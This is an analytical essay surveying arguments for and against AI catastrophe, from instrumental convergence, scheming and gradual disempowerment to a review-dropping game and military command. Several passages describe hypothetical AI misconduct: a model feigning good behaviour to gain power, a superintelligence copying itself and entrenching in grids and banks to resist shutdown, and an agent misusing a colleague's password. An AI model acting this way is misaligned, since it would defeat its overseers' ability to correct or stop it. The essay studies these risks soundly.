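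One objection is that Gallow compares individual plans when he should compare groups of them. Any two plans may be equally likely to be best, yet nearly all the best plans could begin with the same step, such as improving technology. Gallow accepts that an early step which leads to more choices features in more plans. But those plans also leave more to chance, which counts against them, and he has "no idea" which effect would be stronger in a particular case.

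However, Gallow's result is less reassuring about commercial agents than about arbitrary minds, because companies don't choose their agents' desires at random. They want agents that can finish long, difficult projects, and staying switched on and having more computing power help more with those than with a trip to buy milk. Even the bias towards keeping one's goals is disputed. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* argues that rationality doesn't require it, because an agent that drops a goal no longer has that goal to fail at.

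Thorstad adds that a catastrophe requires agents to pursue power to an extreme degree. Most people want money but would not rob a bank even if they could get away with it, because they care about other things too. He argues that language models also understand such limits. When he asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up cancer research, it refused and gave moral reasons. This counts against the picture of an AI that takes every instruction literally, but it only shows what a model says in conversation. Experiments are needed to find out what models do when a rule prevents them from finishing a task.

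Training might also teach a system the wrong limits, as with the booking agent that learned to use a colleague's password. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) warns that developers who penalise the power-seeking they notice could reward power-seeking that is harder to detect.

### Counting possible goals

In a 2024 essay, *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope criticized counting arguments in general. They focused on an argument about scheming, in which a model behaves well during training so that it can gain power later. The argument is that training will probably produce a schemer, because a great many goals would give a model a reason to scheme and few goals are the ones its developers want. Belrose and Pope replied that the same reasoning would prove that neural networks can't learn. For any set of training examples,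 far more mathematical functions fit the examples but give nonsense on new cases than fit the examples and get new cases right. Yet trained networks often do well on new cases.

Thorstad makes a similar point with the example of an old lady who needs help crossing the street. He could harm her in many more ways than he could help her, but adding more possible ways to harm her doesn't make him any more likely to do so.

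Defenders of counting reply that Belrose and Pope counted the wrong things. Training searches through settings of a network's parameters, and many more settings produce simple functions than complicated ones, so counting settings correctly predicts that networks will generalise. That is a fair answer about neural networks, but it doesn't restore the conclusion about scheming, because nobody has done the corresponding count for goals, and it might favour honest models. Russell's coffee argument doesn't depend on this dispute, because it starts with one specified goal and doesn't count anything.

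### *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute present the strongest form of the pessimistic case today in their September 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that if anyone builds a superintelligence using anything like current methods, literally everyone will die. Yudkowsky had already written in 2023, in a passage that Gallow quotes, that everyone's death is "the obvious thing that would happen".

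Yudkowsky and Soares start from the fact that developers can neither set a model's goals directly nor read them afterwards. They expect training to leave the model with strange preferences that only loosely resemble what the developers wanted, and they too compare this to evolution and human tastes. They then use instrumental convergence to argue that a superintelligence could satisfy such preferences better without people, who take up resources and might build a rival.

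They also argue that humanity gets only one real attempt. Developers can learn from their mistakes while AI is too weak to defeat them, but those lessons have to hold for the first system that is strong enough. They compare this to launching a space probe, which engineers can test on the ground but can't repair after launch. They want an international agreement to stop the development of superintelligence.

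The philosopher William MacAskill criticised the comparison with evolution in his review of the book, because developers can test a model, look inside it and train it again, as evolution could not. He also criticised the book for treating imperfect alignment as if it meant catastrophic misalignment. Thorstad's paper gives the example of an AI that cares slightly too much about people drinking green tea, which is misaligned but threatens no one. In the magazine *Asterisk*, Clara Collier objected that the argument about a single attempt depends on a sudden leap in AI's abilities, which the book does little to defend. If progress is gradual, developers can practise on systems nearly as capable as the dangerous one.

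Defenders of the book answer that even gradual progress must at some point produce the first system that could win. That is true, but it doesn't show that developers would learn nothing about that system from the last safe one, and the book's near-certain conclusion depends on their learning almost nothing. The critics' argument depends on those earlier tests being informative, but a system that behaves well only because people would catch it misbehaving would pass them.

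## The argument that people would notice and stop a dangerous system

Yudkowsky and Soares think humanity gets one real attempt at controlling a superintelligence. Many sceptics think it gets a long series of them, because an AI could become dangerous only if people first made several decisions in its favour. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, call this the checkpoints argument. They pieced it together from books, articles and interviews, so its supporters needn't each hold all of it. It starts from the premise that a superintelligence would have to get past several checkpoints before it could threaten humanity:

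1. People decide whether to build it at all.
2. People supply the energy, chips and buildings it needs, and could stop supplying them.
3. People decide whether to automate the whole economy.
4. People decide whether to give it access to weapons of mass destruction.
5. People can switch it off if it begins to look dangerous.

According to this argument, people also have a chance to intervene at every checkpoint, so humanity can prevent a catastrophe by making good decisions.

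Pinker argues that people can choose not to build a dangerous system. He grants that one can imagine a doomsday computer that is malevolent, all-powerful and tamperproof, but his advice is "don't build one". Eric Schmidt, then chairman of Google's parent company Alphabet, asked in 2016, "Don't you think humans would notice this happening?" and suggested that they would then turn the computers off. By 2023 Schmidt was calling AI an existential risk, but Swoboda and colleagues note that he was mainly worried about malicious people using it. He may therefore still believe that people would turn off a dangerous system.

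The AI researcher Blake Richards and three co-authors developed the point about resources in the magazine *Noema* in 2023, arguing that a superintelligence would need people to provide its electricity, chips and data centres. It would presumably realise this and try to preserve humanity, which would matter to it as much as oxygen-producing plants matter to us. It could do without people only in a fully automated economy, and they argue that this is so far off that humanity will have many chances to reconsider along the way. Richards and his co-authors accept that an AI in control of weapons of mass destruction could kill many people, and they want everyone to try to stop governments from building such a system.

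An AI that depends on people has a reason to keep them alive, but most people want more than survival. A dairy farmer depends on cows and looks after them well, but the cows don't run the farm. An AI's dependence on people also shrinks as companies automate mines, factories and power stations for ordinary commercial reasons.

The checkpoints argument shows at most that people *can* prevent a catastrophe, which few of those who fear AI would dispute. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, tried to use the first checkpoint by publishing an open letter that asked for a six-month pause in AI development. Anyone who concludes that people *will* prevent a catastrophe must also assume that they would recognise a dangerous system before building it and would cooperate to stop anyone from building it.

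### Before and after a superintelligence exists

Swoboda and colleagues doubt both assumptions. New models have shown abilities that their developers did not predict, and methods for explaining what happens inside a model sometimes produce explanations that are plausible but wrong. As for cooperation, no leading AI company joined the pause that the 2023 letter called for. Swoboda and colleagues ask why companies that wouldn't stop when AI was earning them little would stop when far more is at stake. But the companies may have ignored the letter because they thought the 2023 models were safe to build on, and those models did not escape anyone's control, so the example is weaker evidence than it seems.

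Governments could force companies to stop. *My thoughts on the social response to AI risk* predicted that society would give AI something close to the attention it deserves, and took President Biden's executive order on AI safety as a clear sign of this. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025. *Won't the situation get better once governments get more involved?* (2025), part of the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares' book, says that by August 2025 no government had come close to a serious response. This record doesn't prove that governments would ignore a visible disaster, but the argument holds only if they act before one happens.

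The other four checkpoints come after a superintelligence exists, and Swoboda and colleagues think these checkpoints depend on people still being able to outwit it. By definition, it would be far better than people at planning and persuasion. It could earn money on financial markets, talk people into helping it, and break into weapons systems through software flaws that nobody else had found. If it had reasons to stay running, as instrumental convergence implies, it would expect someone to try to switch it off. It could prepare by copying itself elsewhere, or by becoming so embedded in power grids and banks that switching it off would cause chaos.

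This reply is persuasive about a system that surpasses everyone at nearly everything, but mostly because that definition already assumes the system would outdo the people trying to stop it. It leaves open how a system only somewhat better than people would fare against thousands of engineers with their own AI tools and physical access to the machines. A very large model also can't run on any computer, and data centres are hard to hide. But the point about power grids and banks applies to ordinary systems too, since a bank can't turn off its payment system for a week to look into a fault.

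### *AI as Normal Technology*

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, make the most developed case that people will stay in control of AI in *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. Their case doesn't rely on people stopping a dangerous system at the last minute. Although they call AI "normal", they compare it to electricity and the internet and expect its capabilities to keep increasing indefinitely. They object to treating AI as a separate species that people will have to contain.

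Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish intelligence from power, which they define as the ability to modify one's environment. People today have much the same brains as their distant ancestors, but they can alter the planet's climate because they have better knowledge and tools. Narayanan and Kapoor see AI as another such tool, so they compare AI acting alone with people using AI. They think AI alone will be far ahead in relatively few tasks, such as chess. They predicted that it would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading people to act against their own interests. AI forecasters have since improved so much that the prediction about forecasting looks much less likely to hold.

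Narayanan and Kapoor argue that greater capability leads to loss of control only if capable systems also gain power, so they focus on limiting that power. People who fear superintelligence concentrate instead on giving it the right goals, because they doubt that anyone could keep power from such a system.

They expect to have decades to work out how. A new method has to become a product, people have to learn to use it, and then organisations and laws have to change around it. When factory owners replaced steam engines with electric power, the benefits took nearly 40 years to show up in productivity figures, because owners had to redesign factories around the production line and change how they trained and hired workers. Adoption is even slower where mistakes are dangerous. A tool from the health software company Epic for predicting sepsis did well in the company's own tests, then missed two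 thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so it was partly predicting what the doctor already suspected.

In the meantime, organisations can control AI much as they control other risky machinery. They can audit a system before using it, give it access only to what its task requires, make its actions reversible, and fit a circuit breaker that stops it when something goes wrong. Stock markets adopted new circuit breakers after the Flash Crash of 2010, in which automated trading probably played a part. AI systems would also have to prove reliable in small jobs first. If a robot told to get paperclips from the shop as quickly as possible steals them, its owner will switch it off and its makers will redesign it long before anyone lets it run a factory.

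A deceptive system might behave well in small jobs so that people would trust it with large ones. The argument about paperclips doesn't cover this case, because the system would pass the early tests. Narayanan and Kapoor call deception an engineering problem, because developers can look inside a system, use other AI to catch it lying, and strengthen whatever it might attack. These measures are sensible, but safeguards have to work in practice, and OpenAI's sandbox failed in July 2026.

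Narayanan and Kapoor don't rely on Pinker's advice either. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in May 2026, they argued that governments can't keep advanced AI from spreading for long, because the techniques are widely known, AI has no equivalent of enriched uranium, and models that anyone can download are only months behind the best. They would rather spend the effort on resilience, such as helping hospitals and power companies find and fix flaws in their software. So the sceptics disagree about which checkpoint would stop a dangerous system.

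### How the forecast of slow adoption has fared

The forecast did well in its first year. The Indian Express' *Tech leaders are all in on AI. The public, not so much* reported early in 2026 that 80% of firms in a large National Bureau of Economic Research survey saw no effect of AI on their productivity or employment. At the end of 2025, 38% of employees told the pollster Gallup their workplace had integrated AI, almost the same as three months earlier. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said its spread felt "surprisingly slow". The journalist Derek Thompson, who disagrees with Narayanan and Kapoor about AI's dangers, accepted in 2026 that the American economy looked much as they had predicted, with average growth and unemployment below 5%. *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption* (2026), a talk given to historians in November and published by the newsletter How to Think About Technology,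 described people's adoption of AI as so normal that it was boring.

In July 2026, Narayanan said in AI as Normal Technology's *What will be left for us to work on?* that the slowest stage, in which organisations rebuild themselves around AI, had not really begun even in software engineering, where workers had taken up AI agents unusually fast. He blamed this partly on unreliable agents. An agent that completes 70% of its tasks may always succeed at the same 70%, in which case a company can safely give it those tasks. Or it may have a 30% chance of failing at any task, which makes it of little use without supervision. His team found that agents' accuracy rose dramatically over about two years, but their reliability by only 5 to 10 percentage points.

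He also said that AI would undermine the forecast if it automated the research needed to build better AI. He takes the possibility seriously but thinks that regulation, clinical trials and the habits of organisations would still slow its effects. In an earlier AI as Normal Technology guide, from September 2025, he and Kapoor admitted that their whole thesis was more likely to be wrong if AI achieved this.

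*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* describes two trials, in each of which agents had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing to answer the main question of an unpublished research paper. The paper's original authors graded the results. In both trials the agents did all the engineering without help but made no substantial progress on the question. Two papers are a small sample, and developers have released stronger models since.

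Even if adoption stays slow on average, it may not be slow where it matters most. AI companies use their own products heavily, and they also decide what to build next. A bank that waits ten years before trusting an AI agent doesn't slow down a laboratory that already uses thousands of them. Narayanan and Kapoor also concede that criminals can misuse AI without waiting for any organisation to adopt it. A system that has escaped wouldn't have to wait for adoption either.

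*AI is not normal technology* accepts that AI's effects may be gradual at first, but denies that this makes AI like earlier technologies. Mounk raised a similar doubt in *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn't All That Revolutionary*, telling Narayanan that a change on the scale of electricity still seems pretty abnormal even if it takes decades. A slow change gives people more time to object, but also time to get used to each step.

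### Handing over control a little at a time

Kulveit and colleagues, in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), argue that people could lose control of their future even without a sudden advance in AI or a hostile machine. They observe that economies, cultures and states serve human interests partly because they can't function without humans. People influence these systems by voting and choosing what to buy, but also by being needed. If AI can do most of what people do, and do it more cheaply, that influence fades.

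Most people earn money by working, and firms decide what to produce based on what people buy. If AI does the work, the income goes to the owners of the AI, and firms gain more by selling to those owners and to one another than to people with little money. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) traces a similar path to its worst outcome, in which people lose their jobs and then can't afford what they need to survive.

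Culture has always depended on people to create and spread stories, arguments and beliefs. This roughly limits how harmful an idea can be, because an idea that ruins everyone who accepts it soon runs out of followers. If AI writes most of what people read and keeps many of them company, ideas can spread because they suit AI systems or hold people's attention, and whether they benefit anyone matters less.

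States need citizens to pay taxes, work in government offices and serve in the army and police. That gives citizens bargaining power, and a ruler who wants to fire on a crowd has to find soldiers who will do it. A government that relied on taxes from AI companies and used AI for administration and policing could ignore its citizens at much less risk. Political scientists have long made a similar argument about governments that rely on oil revenue.

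People normally use one institution to correct another, as when workers who lose their jobs elect a government that taxes those who gained. Kulveit and colleagues worry that the economy, culture and the state would weaken together, each making the others worse. AI companies could use their wealth to influence laws, and AI-written media could persuade voters that nothing was wrong. A country that restricted AI might also fall behind its competitors.

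On this account, people pass the checkpoints willingly and may not notice. Richards and his co-authors expect humanity to see a fully automated economy coming and reconsider. But the economy could become fully automated through millions of separate purchases, as one firm replaces its bookkeepers and another its drivers, and no buyer would be deciding whether humanity should stay in charge.

One weakness of the argument is that people can have influence without being economically useful. Pensioners do no paid work, yet politicians in many countries are afraid to upset them. If people kept their votes, and either owned shares in AI companies or received an income from taxes on them, they might keep their power even after losing their jobs. This could well work for a time. But today's pensioners live among workers who hope to draw a pension themselves, and no state has yet had to look after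 a whole population that it didn't need.

Past predictions of mass unemployment have also often failed. Narayanan points out that cash machines made it cheaper to open bank branches, which then hired more tellers, and that the number of radiologists has grown since Hinton predicted that AI would make them nearly extinct. He expects more and more jobs to consist of directing and checking AI. These examples are good evidence against a sudden collapse in employment. But in all of them people remained better than machines at an important part of the job, and Kulveit and colleagues are describing a time when that is no longer true.

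*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) notes that its account, like a related one by the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, assumes that AI keeps advancing without interruption while people gradually lose influence. That is a large assumption, because AI companies need investors, electricity and planning permission, and a country with mass unemployment might refuse to provide them. Protests would be more likely to work before a government had automated its police.

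Narayanan and Kapoor worry more about slow social harms from AI than about a machine revolt. They think these harms are extremely serious but unlikely to threaten humanity's existence. In his July 2026 talk, Narayanan said that a world in which AI owned companies and hired and fired people would be catastrophic for human dignity and democracy, even if the AI were perfectly aligned. He and Kulveit therefore agree that alignment isn't enough, but Narayanan is more confident that people will refuse to hand over that much control.

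### Two firms and a slow reviewer

People are less likely to refuse if refusing puts them out of business. Suppose two rival lenders use AI agents to assess loan applications, and staff at each check every decision. In this invented example, the market is worth 10 a year, and the firms split it equally if they are equally fast. If only one firm drops human review, its faster service wins it 8 and leaves the other with 2. Dropping review also leads to mistakes that cost the firm an average of 2 a year. Each firm therefore earns more by dropping review, whatever the other does, but if both drop it, each earns 3 instead of 5.

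| | B keeps review | B drops review |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps review** | A gets 5, B gets 5 | A gets 2, B gets 6 |
| **A drops review** | A gets 6, B gets 2 | A gets 3, B gets 3 |

If B keeps its review, A gets 6 by dropping its own and 5 by keeping it. If B drops its review, A gets 3 by dropping its own and 2 by keeping it. So A does better by dropping review whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both drop it and get 3 each, when they would have got 5 each if both had kept it. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

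Let *s* be the business that a firm gains by dropping review, which is 3 here whether the firm is overtaking its rival or catching up. Let *c* be the cost to the firm of the extra mistakes, which is 2. Each firm does better by dropping review whenever *s* is greater than *c*. But when both drop it, neither is faster than the other, and each loses *c*. So whenever *c* is greater than 0 and less than *s*, both firms drop review, although both would prefer that both kept it. If customers bear all the damage, *c* is 0, and both firms still drop review but end up no worse off than if both had kept it.

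This also weakens a hopeful reply to Kulveit and colleagues, that people could ask trustworthy AI advisers to warn them before they give up too much. An honest adviser could explain the whole table to firm A, but it would still have to say that if A is deciding alone, it does better to drop review.

Narayanan and Kapoor accept part of this. They think a person who has to approve every action either becomes a rubber stamp or "is outcompeted by a less safe solution". They prefer auditing, and monitoring that calls in a person only when something looks wrong. Such methods help by reducing *s*. If they made careful firms nearly as fast as careless ones, so that *s* fell from 3 to 1, both firms would keep their checks.

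Governments can also raise *c*. Suppose the mistakes do 5 worth of damage a year in total, of which borrowers bear 3. If the law makes the firm pay for all of it, a firm with a careful rival earns 3 by dropping review and 5 by keeping it. With a careless rival, it earns 0 by dropping review and 2 by keeping it, so both firms keep it. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, this is how dangerous races ended in industries such as meatpacking and aviation. Narayanan and Kapoor also point to self-driving cars, where the cautious company Waymo did well while its more aggressive rival Cruise lost its licence and fell behind. They admit that social media went differently, partly because it is hard to trace a harm to a particular product. Gradual disempowerment would be even harder to trace, because no court could work out which company's software had caused citizens to lose influence.

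The firms could instead agree to keep human review, but a promise alone doesn't change the numbers in the table, so someone has to penalize firms that break it. If inspectors have a probability *d* of catching a firm that drops review, and the fine is *F*, the expected fine *dF* has to be more than *s* − *c*, which is 1 in the example. If inspectors catch half of the offenders, the fine has to be more than 2.

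Rivals who compete year after year may be able to keep an agreement without inspectors. Suppose each firm keeps its review until the other drops its own, and then drops its review for good. A firm that breaks the agreement earns 6 instead of 5 in the first year, a gain of 1, but 3 instead of 5 in every later year, a loss of 2. If it values income a year from now at a fraction δ of the same income today, those later losses are worth 2δ/(1 − δ) today. They outweigh the gain when δ is more than 1/3, so even a fairly impatient firm would have reason to keep the agreement. But each firm must be able to see what the other is doing, and the agreement fails if a one-year lead is enough to drive the rival out of the market for good.

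Narayanan and Kapoor see no obvious reason for countries to race in this way, because most accidents would happen in the careless country. They leave military AI out of their analysis, saying that it involves secret capabilities and needs separate study. Armed forces have no common regulator that could fine them, and they hide what their systems can do. A side that expects to win a war quickly also has little reason to fear what its enemy will do next year.

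## The argument that command will stay with human officers

Many people expect armed forces to keep humans in command permanently, even though armed forces may have more reason than any company to automate a decision before a rival does. The Special Competitive Studies Project's *Reimagining Command and Control* (2024) calls command "the essential human task in war". The technology journalist Alex Kantrowitz gave a popular version of the claim in the Freethink interview *Technology expert tells us why the AI "doomer" narrative is all wrong*. He said AI might read your PDF and tell you what is interesting in it, but "we're not giving these things access to the nuclear codes".

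Kantrowitz was describing present policy on the use of nuclear weapons, the decision that states guard most closely. A country could always leave that decision to humans and still let software choose which bridges to bomb. An argument that armed forces will never hand over command has to cover ordinary operations and still apply in thirty years. People usually give three reasons: the law requires a person to answer for every order, machines lack the ability to command, and armies would refuse to give command away.

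### A person who can stand trial

A court can try an officer whose order leads to a massacre, but trying a computer program would serve little purpose because it has no liberty to lose. The political scientist Jon Lindsay points out in *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* that armed forces hold commanders accountable for their decisions and may investigate controversial ones in courts martial. Commanders in turn press their subordinates to explain their reasoning, which is hard to do with a system whose reasoning nobody can follow.

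This is a good reason to insist on a human commander, and it gives officers a personal motive to check what a machine recommends. But an officer can be responsible for a decision without having made it. When a warship runs aground, the navy may well blame the captain, even if the captain was asleep and a junior officer had the watch. A court could likewise hold a general responsible for a campaign planned entirely by software. Governments can also change their laws, and an enemy may have different ones.

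### Explaining a strange formation

Hunter and Bowen (2023), in *We'll never have a model of an AI major-general*, argue that machines are unfit for command because they use the wrong kind of logic. War, they say, requires abduction (reasoning from a puzzling observation to its best explanation), while machine learning relies on induction (generalising from past cases).

*Fighting with Data* (Pfaff, 2026), a monograph from the US Army War College Press, gives examples of induction and abduction. An officer who expects an attack on seeing a V formation, because enemy vehicles have attacked every time they moved in one, is using induction. The staff use abduction when armoured vehicles appear in a valley, too spread out for a defence and too irregular for an attack, and no list of past formations would explain them. They suggest that the vehicles are a feint, or that they are protecting something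 valuable such as air defences, and then look for radio signals or supply traffic that would fit one explanation or the other.

Hunter and Bowen argue that neither form of logic can replace the other, so more data and computing power will not make AI fit for tactical or strategic command. In their notes, they say the biggest hurdle is that some questions are undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can answer them correctly in every case. They cite a proof that the card game Magic: The Gathering is complex enough to produce such questions, and war is presumably no simpler.

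But undecidability limits human commanders too. No player has a method for working out the winner from every possible position in Magic, yet some players win far more often than others. Likewise, a general only has to make better decisions than the enemy's general.

The argument about logic is harder to answer, but it relies on inferring what a system can do from how it learned. People also learn from past cases, and some become good at explaining strange formations. *The Incalculability of the Generated Text* discusses the work of the philosopher Luciana Parisi, who disputes the premise and claims that machine learning already relies on abduction as well as induction. Pfaff thinks AI is particularly valuable for supporting abduction. In his example, a model flags the formation as odd and searches earlier reports for a precedent, while soldiers propose the explanations.

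Datanami's *U.S. Pursues 'Abductive' Reasoning to Divine Intent* (2018) described a US defence research programme to build software that would produce rival interpretations of events from conflicting and possibly deceptive reports. A company working on it said that large-scale systems for abductive reasoning did not yet exist. Today anyone can get five explanations of an odd event from a language model. They may not be good enough to risk lives on, but testing could measure their quality, and Hunter and Bowen's argument depends on the stronger claim that machines can't reason abductively at all.

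### What a prediction leaves undecided

Goldfarb and Lindsay make a more durable argument in *Artificial Intelligence in War* (2020) and develop it further in *Prediction and Judgment* (2022). They divide a decision into data, prediction, judgement and action. Prediction means filling in missing information, such as what an object in a photograph is or whether it will rain tomorrow. Judgement means deciding how much each possible outcome matters. You can't decide whether to take an umbrella from the forecast alone, because the decision also depends on how much you mind getting wet.

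Goldfarb and Lindsay expect easier prediction to increase the demand for judgement, much as cheaper bread increases the demand for butter. The more predictions an army has, the more often someone has to decide what to do about them.

Suppose software estimates a 70% chance that a convoy is carrying ammunition and a 30% chance that it is carrying refugees. If the commander counts destroying the ammunition as +10 and killing the refugees as −30, the expected value of firing is 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 30 = −2, so the commander should hold fire. If the commander instead counts killing the refugees as −20, the expected value is 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = +1, so the commander should fire. The prediction is the same in both cases, and no amount of data about convoys can determine whether −30 or −20 is right.

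Goldfarb and Lindsay sort military tasks by how good the data are and how hard the judgement is:

| | Plentiful data | Sparse data |
|---|---|---|
| **Clear goals** | Machines have the advantage, as in logistics and administration | Automation is risky, as in targeting errors |
| **Difficult judgement** | People and machines work together, as in intelligence and planning | People have the advantage, as in strategy and command |

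Their argument also shows how a commander can hand decisions to software. If hitting refugees is scored at −30, firing is worthwhile whenever the probability of ammunition is above 75%. After setting that threshold once, the commander could let software fire at every convoy above it without further approval. Goldfarb and Lindsay accept that automation can follow when people can specify their judgement in advance, and that this tends to concentrate decisions at the top. One general might then stay in command while hundreds of junior officers had nothing left to decide.

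They doubt that war often allows this. An enemy who learns where the line is will put refugees in the ammunition trucks. Lindsay also examines eight conditions that make a task suitable for machine learning, including many comparable past cases, clear feedback and a problem that doesn't change quickly, and finds that war rarely meets them.

Choosing the wrong thing to measure can be disastrous even without AI. Gallitelli (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Military Decision-Making Process*, recalls that American forces in Vietnam measured progress by counting enemy dead. Units exaggerated the figures to please their superiors, and the count revealed little about the enemy's determination. A later study found that only 2% of American commanders thought it an effective measure. A machine told to maximise the body count would have pursued the wrong aim more efficiently, which supports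 Goldfarb and Lindsay's argument. But people with full command authority chose that measure and kept using it, so a fair comparison is between machines and real commanders, not ideal ones.

Even if war will always need judgement, people may not always supply it. A tired officer can ask a language model how to weigh refugees against ammunition, and may well get an answer. Nothing in the economics prevents the officer from handing over that question, though it would be wrong to do so.

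### Officers who want to keep their jobs

Military habits and interests also weigh against giving command to machines. The US Army favours an approach called mission command, in which senior officers set the goal and leave much of the method to subordinates, who can see things that headquarters can't. An officer who has built a career on such initiative is unlikely to welcome a machine that gives the orders.

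Theo Lipsky, a US Army captain who teaches at West Point, defends this tradition in an essay for the Modern War Institute, but he doesn't trust the army to preserve it without effort. He warns that if every officer consults the same model, the army will have centralised command in that model without any general ordering it. He compares the models to the generals in Tolstoy's *War and Peace*, who see patterns in a battle that aren't there. Lipsky wants officers to learn to write plans without AI before they are allowed to use it, and not to outsource the writing of campaigns or orders. That "sounds obvious now, but soon may not", he adds.

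Institutional self-interest can favour machines, too. Lindsay observes that military services and defence contractors have political and economic incentives to oversell AI and undervalue the human work it depends on. An authoritarian government that fears a coup by powerful officers may also want weapons that need few soldiers, in which case the officers' attachment to their own authority is a reason to replace them.

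### "We should not" and "we cannot"

That last point comes from Hill and Gerras (2024), two professors at the US Army War College. Their essay *Beyond Belief* is the most direct reply to the idea that command must stay human. It is about what they call empowered military AI, which would make lethal or other high-stakes decisions independently and under great uncertainty. They think people find this so frightening that they mistake "we should not do it" for "we cannot do it", and they note that the history of war is full of things people should not have done.

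The legal argument is a reason why armies should not hand over command, and the argument from tradition is a reason why they might not want to. Only Hunter and Bowen's argument, and part of Goldfarb and Lindsay's, is about what machines can do. It is easy to confuse these arguments and treat a moral objection as a forecast.

In an earlier essay in the same series, Gerras and Hill examine the belief that intuition gives human commanders a permanent advantage. Some people believe that humans have spiritual access to truth, a claim that no experiment could confirm or refute. Others trust evolved gut feelings, but those feelings also lead people to think that the earth is flat. The best case is for expert intuition, such as that of experienced firefighters, who quickly match a fire to others they have seen and find a workable plan. But the psychologist Daniel Kahneman concluded that such intuition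 is reliable only where the environment is fairly predictable and people get repeated practice and learn promptly whether they were right. War largely lacks these conditions, and people may die from a bad decision before they can learn from it.

Lindsay uses almost the same facts about war to argue against automation. Scarce practice and poor feedback are bad for both machines and generals, so they don't establish which would do better. Gerras and Hill say we should test both to find out.

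Their proposal has a weakness that the computer scientist David Parnas identified in the 1980s, when he resigned from an advisory panel on President Reagan's planned missile defence system. He objected that nobody could test the software under realistic conditions before the war in which it had to work. Simulations can mislead. In 2020 an AI beat a human F-16 pilot in a simulated dogfight, but Hunter and Bowen cite Goldfarb and Lindsay's observation that a simpler threat fooled the system because it had adapted too closely to complicated ones.

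Hill and Gerras also contradict themselves by asking for testing instead of speculation, then recommending the assumption that AI *will* surpass human decision-making in war and that this is inevitable. They say that repeated failure in good-faith research, probably over decades and at a cost of hundreds of billions of dollars, would prove them wrong. Until that research has been done, their confidence is no better founded than Hunter and Bowen's.

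### Combat too fast for people

Human commanders may be too slow to use their judgement, even if it is better than any machine's. Hill and Gerras quote Frank Kendall, then the US Air Force secretary: "If the human is in the loop, you will lose." Hill and Gerras expect people to become a bottleneck in fast operations and to take risky shortcuts to keep up.

Elsa Kania, an American analyst of the Chinese armed forces, found that some Chinese military thinkers anticipate a "singularity" on the battlefield, when human thought can no longer keep pace with combat. She judged that China's military might be less reluctant than others to take people out of the loop if doing so gave it an advantage. Scharre uses "singularity" in the same sense in *Hyperwar*. In an interview with Rodriguez, he asked how anyone would end a war fought at superhuman speed, and said that we don't have good answers.

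These writings are evidence of what some strategists expect, not of what Chinese commanders have agreed to. Hill and Gerras think China's ageing population, fear of the United States and wish for control over its own army will push it towards autonomous systems. The wish for control could also discourage their use, since a leader who distrusts his generals may not trust a machine he can't understand.

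Speed matters most in tasks such as shooting down missiles or fighting swarms of drones. Governments have more time to choose the aims of a war, but fast fighting can limit their choices. If two automated forces exchange fire for ten minutes before either government hears about it, the two countries may already be at war by the time their governments can exercise their right to decide.

### What success in mathematics shows

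Kantrowitz also said that AI "cannot really generalize beyond its training data". Results from 2026 have refuted the strong form of this claim. AI systems have solved famous open problems in mathematics, and the solutions can't have been in the training data because nobody had found them. Agents also now finish day-long software tasks, which require them to keep to a plan, notice mistakes and try something else. So the argument that machines only repeat old patterns no longer works for command either. In their notes, Hunter and Bowen dismiss general AI as something that exists only in science fiction, with no known research programme that could lead to it. That claim looks much less secure than it did in 2023.

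But mathematics and programming suit machines better than war does. A proof is right or wrong, and a computer can often check it. Software usually comes with tests that show whether it works. A system can also fail at a hundred problems and still get credit for solving the next, whereas an army would not survive that many defeats. In Goldfarb and Lindsay's terms, these tasks have clear goals, and a system can produce much of its own practice data.

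A mathematician also has no opponent. In 2023, years after Go programs had overtaken the best human players, a person beat a leading program by steering it into positions it handled badly. An enemy would constantly look for such weaknesses. Forecasting world events, at which AI has also improved a great deal, is closer to a commander's work because it involves other people's intentions. But a forecaster doesn't have to act on the forecast, and usually nobody is trying to make it wrong.

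Language models have done less well in direct tests of military planning. In experiments at the US Army War College with staff officers from US Army Northern Command, described in Military Strategy Magazine, the models could not calculate reliably, reason properly about geography or keep track of information over long periods. Pfaff reports that one commercial planning tool would guess when asked how fast a force could cross a piece of terrain. These serious faults are good reasons not to hand over planning to those models now. But engineers can fix faults of this kind, for instance by connecting the model to a calculator and a map, so they are weak evidence that planning should never be handed over to AI.

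So the ability argument no longer holds as a matter of logic, but machines' success in mathematics and software hasn't shown that one could command an army well. Armies might also hand decisions to a machine that commands badly if they believed it commanded well or thought they had no time to do anything else.

### Who holds command and who makes the choice

An officer can keep formal authority over a decision that a machine effectively makes. With a strike, this happens when the officer's own opinion could not change the outcome, because the officer has no time to form one or no information apart from the machine's.

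Generals have always relied on others to narrow their options. A human staff may consider twenty plans and present three, and the general is still considered to be in command. The general can question the staff officers, who may disagree with one another and will have to answer for bad work. Those checks are weaker if software narrows a thousand plans to three, especially if the people who might have objected are no longer there. According to Pfaff, the US Army's XVIII Airborne Corps used AI to run its fire support with 20 people, work that needed significantly more during the Iraq War. He thinks the remaining staff spend less time compiling information and more time testing what it means. That would leave the choice with people, provided they do the testing.

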